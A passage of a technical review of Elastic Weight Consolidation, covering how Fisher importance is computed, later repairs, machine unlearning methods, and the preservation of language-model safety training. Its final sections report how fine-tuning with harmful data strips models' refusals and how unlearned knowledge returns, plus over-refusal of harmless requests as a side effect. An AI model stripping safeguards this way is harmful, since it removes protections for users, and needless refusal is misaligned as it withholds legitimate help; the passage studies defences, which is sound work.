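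The crudest variant sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. It is the easy option in PyTorch, the software most researchers use, because PyTorch's standard operations return the combined gradient of a batch. But the gradients largely cancel when summed. If they average zero and the code takes the mean over a batch of 128, the importance scores are on average 128 times too small.

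van de Ven compared the variants on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, split into five tasks with the task known, and tuned λ separately for each:

| How the Fisher is computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Label in the data (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
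| Labels in the data, squared per batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact calculation leads the empirical versions by about 1.5 points, but this is only suggestive because the standard errors of the five EWC variants are about 0.7 points. The choice of variant has a much larger effect on λ. On split MNIST all five reached about 99%, but the batched variant needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Someone who copies λ from a paper that uses a different variant can therefore end up with almost no protection, or with a network that barely learns.

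van de Ven advises researchers to describe how they compute the Fisher, not to reuse a λ from another paper, and to prefer the exact calculation. When computing time is short, it is better to use fewer examples than a cruder formula. The table supports this last point, since 500 examples took about as long as the batched shortcut and gave slightly higher accuracy.

### What the software libraries compute

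Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, both square the gradient of a whole batch, as van de Ven showed by linking to the lines of code. This probably makes the crudest variant the most common in published results. Mammoth, another library, squares the gradient of one example at a time, using the label in the data, and multiplies the square by the network's probability for that label. This keeps one term of the exact sum and drops the others. Van de Ven's own code includes all five variants. CapyMOA's *EWC*, for streaming data, estimates the Fisher from a small buffer of examples and lets old scores decay. Antonio Carta, one of Avalanche's developers, warned students in lecture slides at the University of Pisa that most code on GitHub computes the empirical Fisher and is often wrong in other subtle ways.

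Anyone using such a library should check whether it squares gradients per example or per batch, where the labels come from, and whether the code averages or sums over examples. They should also check the penalty, because some code omits the factor ½, which doubles the effect of a given λ, and some uses online EWC's single anchor instead of one anchor per task. Any of these choices can change which λ works best, so λ should be tuned again.

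### Vanishing importance

Even with careful code, importance scores can become very small when the network is confident in the correct class. For a last-layer weight that connects a feature h to the output for class k, the gradient of the log-probability is (y_k − p_k)h, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise. The empirical Fisher uses the square of this gradient, which contains the factor (1 − p_k)² when k is the correct class. This factor is 0.16 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, but only 0.0001 at 0.99.

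With labels sampled from the model, the correct class is drawn with probability p and contributes (1 − p)², and another class is drawn with probability 1 − p and contributes p². The average is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The Fisher information therefore also shrinks, but by a factor of 24 instead of 1,600.

A larger λ would make up for the smaller scores if they all shrank equally, but it cannot correct the imbalance between examples. Van de Ven and Tolias needed unusually large values of λ on split MNIST, and suggested that the tasks were so easy that the gradients had almost disappeared by the end of training. The imbalance arises because, under the empirical Fisher, one uncertain prediction can count as much as 1,600 confident ones, so the scores mostly reflect the examples the network has learned least well.

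The low scores are accurate close to the anchor, where a small change hardly affects a confident prediction, but they understate the rise in loss when the weights move further. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 means that the correct class's logit is about 4.6 higher than the other. If later training makes the two logits equal, the loss on the example rises by 0.68. A quadratic penalty predicts a rise of 0.10 if it uses the Fisher information and 0.001 if it uses the empirical Fisher. This fits the 2016 noise test, in which adding noise to weights that EWC had scored as irrelevant still affected play.

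### EWC-DR: reversing the logits

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) analysed this fault and proposed a fix that adds one line of code. After training on a task, their method, EWC-DR, multiplies all the logits by −1 before computing the gradients for the importance scores. The correct class, which had the highest logit, now has the lowest, so the network appears badly wrong about examples it had learned well, and their gradients become large. Training on the next task uses the ordinary logits.

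Liu and Chang also found a fault in Memory Aware Synapses. Its importance score grows with a logit's magnitude regardless of sign, so it protects weights that produce strongly negative logits for wrong classes. These weights have little effect on the predicted probabilities, and protecting them makes new tasks harder to learn. EWC-DR reduces this problem without removing it. For images of one class, its last-layer importance summed to 41.4 for the correct class and 11.1 for one wrong class, compared with 25.5 and 18.1 for Memory Aware Synapses. EWC's sum for the correct class was only 0.2.

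The tests used class-incremental learning without replay. On ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes of photographs, the network first learned 50 classes and then ten tasks of five classes each. Its final accuracy was 5.76% with EWC, 13.72% with Memory Aware Synapses and 58.94% with EWC-DR. A network that remembered only the first 50 classes could score at most 50%, so the network with EWC-DR also learned some of the later ones. When the classes arrived in ten equal tasks, the scores were closer together, at 10.60% with EWC, 24.36% with Memory Aware Synapses and 35.02% with EWC-DR.

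These results weaken the 2019 conclusion that penalties fail completely in this setting, but not for long sequences of equal tasks. EWC-DR ended at 17.17% after 20 such tasks. Another method without replay, FeTrIL, which was designed for class-incremental learning, outperformed EWC-DR on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, averaging 65.2% over a ten-task sequence compared with 62.1%.

### Improved EWC: normalising each example

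The reversed logits have no clear link to the curvature of the old loss, and they apply only to classification. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, proposed a more general repair. For each old example n, let g_n be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and r_n its gradient with respect to the network's outputs. The importance of weight i becomes

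F_i = (1/N) Σ_n g_n,i² / (‖r_n‖² + τ).

Without the denominator, this is the empirical Fisher, whose penalty estimates how much each example's loss changes. Dividing by ‖r_n‖² cancels the size of the current error, so the penalty instead estimates how far the output moves away from the set of outputs with the same loss. The constant τ, usually 1% of the median of ‖r_n‖², keeps the division stable, but it also means that importance still vanishes for examples whose error is tiny compared with the rest.

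With two classes and τ = 0, the factors for the correct class compare as follows:

| Probability of the correct class | Empirical Fisher | Fisher | EWC-DR | Improved EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

EWC-DR gives confident predictions more weight than uncertain ones, while Improved EWC weights them equally. The difference matters when some labels are wrong, because a mislabelled example produces a large error. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class problem, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher, but 5% after normalisation.

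The main test used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, divided into ten tasks. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and ran the test with ten different class orders. Improved EWC scored 66.16% and EWC 64.16%, a gain of 2.00 points with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. The λ chosen for each method was the largest one tried, so either might have done better with a stronger penalty. On TRACE, a benchmark of language tasks, Improved EWC scored 56.9% and EWC 57.0%. Training with no penalty also scored 57.0%, so TRACE could hardly have shown which penalty was better.

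### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Wiest also ran a broader comparison that included EWC-DR, which scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R against 59.8% for plain EWC. The gap is smaller than EWC's standard deviation between runs, 3.4 points, and Wiest chose the settings using the same scores that the paper reports. Still, the result is very far from the tenfold improvement on ImageNet-Subset.

Tuning is one likely reason. Wiest searched for the best λ for each method and found 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR. Liu and Chang report a search only for EWC-DR. They built their experiments on PyCIL, and their published pseudocode squares batch gradients, which shrinks EWC's already small scores further. The penalty in their EWC baseline may have been too weak.

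The networks also differed. Liu and Chang trained theirs from scratch, making 200 passes through the first task's data, enough to make most predictions on the training images very confident. Wiest started from a pretrained network and made only two passes per task, training small added matrices while keeping the original weights frozen. If Wiest's network made less confident predictions, its importance values would have shrunk less, leaving less for EWC-DR to correct.

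Weak tuning cannot fully explain EWC-DR's advantage over EWC, because EWC-DR also clearly beat EWC in one of Wiest's own tests, where both methods had a tuned λ. The task was to label every pixel of an image, first with 15 object classes and then with five more. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, EWC scored 9.5%, barely above the 9.2% of unprotected training, while EWC-DR scored 30.8% and Improved EWC 46.8%.

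Memory Aware Synapses also ranks differently against EWC in different studies. It beat EWC in nearly all of Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests but trailed it by 18 points in Wiest's main test on ImageNet-R, even though Benzing found the two methods closely related. Separating the effect of the importance measure from other factors would require rerunning the ImageNet-Subset experiment with per-example gradients and a λ tuned for each method.

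## 2020 to 2026: use in unlearning and in keeping language models safe

The importance scores that continual learning uses to decide which weights to protect can also help identify which weights to change. This made them useful in machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove chosen data, concepts or abilities while keeping the rest.

Part of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy laws, such as the European Union's GDPR, that let people request the deletion of their data. A model keeps what it learned from a photograph even after the photograph is deleted from the database. Retraining the model from scratch without the photograph removes what it learned, but takes a lot of time and computation. Unlearning methods try to reach roughly the same result with less of both. They divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and their results are usually compared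 with a model retrained on the retain set alone.

### Shrinking the weights behind the deleted data

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto removed information from a network by adding random noise to its weights. In a network trained on digits, the noise destroyed filters that had specialised in fives, which brought the network closer to one that had never seen a five. According to *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023), the noise on each weight grows with its Fisher importance to the data being forgotten, relative to the data being kept. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used noise similarly in 2016, but only to test their importance scores.

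Foster and colleagues' own method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), shrinks a few weights and adds no noise. It computes two importance scores for each weight: F_i on the full training data and F_f,i on the forget set. It selects weight i if

F_f,i > α F_i,

and multiplies each selected weight by

β_i = min(c F_i / F_f,i, 1).

The factor β_i is meant to make the change gradual, so that a weight just above the threshold shrinks less than one far above it. Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and c = 1 for most of their tests. With these settings, a weight that matters 20 times as much to the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its size. But every selected weight loses at least 90% of its size, so the rule nearly deletes it.

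Computing F_i on the full training data instead of the retain set saves work, because the program computes the scores only once. Its owner can then discard the data, and each deletion request needs only the forget set. The two versions of F_i are almost identical as long as the forget set is small.

Foster and colleagues made an image classifier forget rockets, one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. SSD changed 1.7% of the weights. The table includes a membership attack, which tries to tell from the network's outputs whether an image was in its training data:

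| Network | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Rockets flagged as training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 80.9% | 93.4% | – |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 1,805 s |
| Golatkar and colleagues' noise | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 28,744 s |
| SSD | 74.5% | 0% | 2.2% | 120 s |

The noise method made the network forget rockets only by reducing its accuracy to about chance, which is 1% for 100 classes. SSD's results were close to the retrained network's and took a fifteenth of the time.

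Unlearning should not always reduce accuracy on the removed images to zero, because unusually low accuracy on certain images can reveal that someone had them removed. When Foster and colleagues removed pictures of the sea from a broader class, a network retrained without them still classified 91.5% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar pictures. After SSD, the figure was 75.4%.

SSD has no mathematical guarantee, and repeated requests eventually damage the network. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) traces the method to EWC and notes that its scores are the empirical Fisher. SSD uses only the ratio of these scores, so it is unaffected if a confident network makes them all smaller by the same factor. The scores require labels. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaced the scores with the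 sensitivity of the output vector's length, much as Memory Aware Synapses does, and reported competitive results.

Later tests of SSD were less favourable. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), SSD consistently cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero but often significantly harmed performance on the other classes, particularly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested how quickly networks relearned the forgotten class when trained on five of the forgotten examples. Networks treated with SSD reached 90% accuracy on the class sooner than networks retrained from scratch without it, and the ranges across runs did not overlap. This suggests that SSD had left some information about the class in place.

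SSD is still a standard baseline. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied it to single records, alongside another Fisher-based edit that changes all the weights in one step. For each weight, this second edit takes the deleted record's gradient relative to the average gradient and divides it by the weight's importance, so the weights that matter least to the data as a whole can move furthest.

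### Selective Amnesia: the penalty as a guard

EWC's penalty can also do its original job during unlearning, which is to protect what the model should keep. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, derived such a method for image generators by running the Bayesian argument for EWC backwards. Their starting point is a model that has learned both the forget set D_f and the retain set D_r, and they want the weights that are most probable given D_r alone. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

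log p(θ | D_r) = log p(θ | D_f, D_r) − log p(D_f | θ) + constant.

EWC approximates the first term on the right with a Gaussian, which gives the usual penalty for moving away from the trained weights. The second term favors weights that make the forget set less probable. The two terms conflict because the Gaussian represents everything the model has learned, including what it should forget.

The formula did not work well by itself, so Heng and Soh made two changes. First, Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce a substitute for what it should forget. For example, a request for the digit 0 yields random pixels, and a request for Brad Pitt yields an ordinary middle-aged man. They needed a substitute because they could compute only a lower bound on the probability of an image for the models they studied, and reducing that bound does not necessarily reduce the probability. Second, they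 added replay, which means the model also trains on images of what it should keep. The model generates these images before unlearning starts, so the method never needs the original dataset.

Before unlearning, a separate classifier gave the model's zeros a 96.7% probability of being zeros, and afterwards 5.8%. Heng and Soh also made a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 forget aeroplanes, and varied the penalty and the replay (a lower Fréchet distance means better images of the other classes):

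| Setting | Probability of aeroplane | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.9% | 9.7 |
| λ = 1 | 70.0% | 19.3 |
| λ = 10 | 15.6% | 9.1 |
| λ = 100 | 23.5% | 8.3 |
| λ = 10, no replay | 73.7% | 126 |

A stronger penalty kept the other images sharper, but at λ = 100 more of the aeroplane remained, as expected from a penalty that also protects the forget set. Dropping replay did far more harm than weakening the penalty tenfold. Heng and Soh did not report a run without any penalty, so the table doesn't show how much replay would achieve alone. Wang and colleagues later found a similar dependence on replay when they used penalties to prevent forgetting in diffusion models.

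The method worked less well on nudity, which many prompts evoke without naming. It reduced nude images in Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, but two methods designed specifically for diffusion models reduced them more. All of these measures score generated images, so they cannot show whether a little retraining would bring the forgotten concept back.

### Unlearning without the retained data

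A provider may have deleted the original data and be unable to generate a replacement. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, with models that recognise emotions in speech. They had only the recordings that the model should forget.

Their method trains the model to give those recordings random wrong labels. To limit the damage, the method also makes slightly altered copies that the model classifies as other emotions, and trains on them with those emotions as labels. These copies stand in for the missing data. An EWC penalty keeps the weights near their old values. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) had already combined altered examples with an importance penalty for image classifiers.

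EWC normally computes importance on the data whose knowledge it should protect. But Ren and colleagues had to compute it on the forget set, so the weights with high scores may be the ones that unlearning needs to change. They write that they convert the scores with an "inverse square-root weighting" and that important weights receive stronger protection. An inverse would give those weights weaker protection, so it is unclear whether their method protects important weights more or less.

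The main experiment used Italian recordings of seven emotions. These are the results for forgetting 30 recordings, as accuracy averaged over the emotions, where guessing would score 14.3%:

| Training | Forgotten recordings | Retained recordings | Unseen speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 99.5% | 90.2% |
| Trained without the 30 recordings | 96.4% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| Random labels | 8.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
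| Random labels, altered copies | 9.3% | 86.4% | 76.6% |
| Random labels, altered copies, EWC | 3.6% | 94.3% | 84.4% |
| Random labels, retained data | 11.9% | 96.4% | 85.2% |

With EWC added, the model performed almost as well as with a method that had access to the retained data. The penalty may not explain the whole gain, because Ren and colleagues also allowed much smaller changes to the copies when they used EWC. With 100 recordings to forget, adding EWC raised accuracy on the retained recordings only from 77.5% to 79.1%.

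A larger concern is that the method teaches the model to fail on these recordings, which is not the same as removing their influence. In the second row, a model that had never heard the 30 recordings still classified 96.4% of them correctly, so the unlearned model's 3.6% is far from what retraining without them would give. The study measures accuracy straight after unlearning and does not test whether further training restores it.

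### The alignment tax

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then align it, which means training it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Alignment can weaken abilities the model already had, a form of forgetting that researchers call the alignment tax. Later fine-tuning can in turn weaken the alignment.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, usually by having a second model score them. As the scores rose during training, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

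They compared several remedies, including two penalties on the distance from the weights before RLHF, one based on the sum of absolute changes (L1) and the other on squared changes (L2). Both treat all weights alike. The main comparison had no Fisher-weighted penalty, so it did not test EWC directly. All the remedies reduced the tax but also reduced alignment somewhat. The best trade-off came from model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the weights before and after RLHF and needs no penalty during training.

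Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much old text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think this is because the original training was broad and their replayed text covered only about 0.01% of it. EWC would face a related difficulty, because its scores must also be computed from a sample of the old data.

### Safety training as the old task

Refusing harmful requests is a much narrower skill, and a company that offers fine-tuning normally still has the data it used to teach the model to refuse. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety training as task A and a customer's fine-tuning as task B. They trained LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included to keep the model from refusing too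 much. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, sentiment classification of film reviews, or Python code.

For EWC, the anchor was the safety-trained model, and the importance scores measured how much each weight mattered to the safety task. Two other methods also keep the new model close to the old one, but through its outputs or internal signals. Learning without Forgetting compares the models' internal signals on the customer's data, so it needs no safety data. Dark Experience Replay stores safety prompts with the old model's logits and trains the new model to reproduce those logits. A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each training step that would increase the loss on them.

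Each cell gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, followed by its score on the new task. The attack rates are averages over three collections of harmful requests, with another language model as the judge:

| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
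| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

EWC made the model safer in all three cases, but the improvement was uneven and sometimes reduced performance on the new task. After mathematics training, the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. After code training, it answered far fewer but had lost more than half of its coding score. The penalty was apparently too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. The study reports only one EWC result per task, so it is unclear whether another λ would have given a better balance. Vanishing importance may also have contributed, since a model that refuses very confidently has small gradients on its refusals.

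Replay also has a practical advantage here. The company owns the safety data, so it gains little from EWC's ability to work without old data. Replay also needs very few stored examples. Dark Experience Replay used 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code.

Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the customer's data harmful. They left EWC out of this test and used only the other three methods in the table, which had balanced safety and task performance better. With plain fine-tuning, attack success rose to between 76.7% and 86.9%. Dark Experience Replay kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%, and with only 50 stored examples the rate was 3.5% after mathematics training. But models trained with Dark Experience Replay also refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning.

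When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, attack success under Learning without Forgetting rose to 55.6%. Like EWC, that method does not train on safety examples during fine-tuning, but it constrains the model differently, so this result does not show how EWC would have performed. Harmful data also breaks EWC's assumption that some set of weights works for both tasks, because it trains the model to answer requests that safety training taught it to refuse.

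### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, built a more elaborate Fisher-based penalty, AlignGuard-LoRA. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W_0 and learns a change ΔW = AB, the product of two small matrices. AlignGuard computes an empirical Fisher matrix, finds the directions in which it is largest, and splits ΔW into a part along those directions, ΔW_A, and the remainder, ΔW_T. It then adds the penalty

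λ_A ‖F^(1/2) ΔW_A‖².

The penalty is anchored at the original model, where ΔW is zero. Unlike diagonal EWC, it accounts for interactions between weights, and it applies only along the selected directions. A further penalty stabilises ΔW_T, and two more discourage overlap between the parts.

Das and colleagues select directions that are meant to matter for safety, but they compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, whereas EWC would use the safety data. A direction that strongly affects performance on a mathematics task may have nothing to do with refusals. In support of their choice, they report that even small changes along the high-Fisher directions noticeably reduced refusals of harmful requests.

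They tested the method on Llama 3 with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. AlignGuard reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, while performance on the new tasks stayed about the same. The main comparison did not include EWC or replay. The main ablation adds the components one at a time but measures task performance, so it cannot show how much of the safety benefit came from the Fisher penalty.

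Das and colleagues also argue that the method reduces forgetting of the original training text. They report, for example, that on scientific papers the error of a curve fitted to the losses fell from 0.48 to 0.31. This means that forgetting became more predictable, but not necessarily that there was less of it.

### Why the penalty does not make a model tamper-resistant

A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive further training by someone who has its weights. EWC's penalty cannot provide this because it is part of the loss, which is chosen by whoever trains the model. Publishing the anchor and importance scores with the model would not help, since an attacker can ignore them. AlignGuard has the same limitation. Alssum and colleagues assume that the company runs the fine-tuning and the customer supplies only data, which is realistic for a hosted service but not for a model that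 anyone can download.

Protecting a downloadable model requires changing its weights before release. Alssum and colleagues briefly describe several methods that attempt this. TAR and Booster simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the model to counteract it. RepNoise trains on harmful data with added noise, and Vaccine prepares the model for disturbances that later training may cause. None of these methods, as Alssum and colleagues describe them, uses EWC's anchor or importance scores. They are also meant to withstand training that their designers do not control, whereas EWC limits how far the weights move during one cooperative training run.

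Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge before release, but the knowledge can return. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an unlearned language model may look robust when an attacker trains it only on retained data, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker also trains it on the forget set. After ten passes through both sets, recovery scores were 0.999 and 0.820 for two established unlearning methods and 0.752 for the most resistant method. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow recovery by repeatedly mixing the model's weights with random ones, which pulls them towards an untrained state instead of holding them near their old values.
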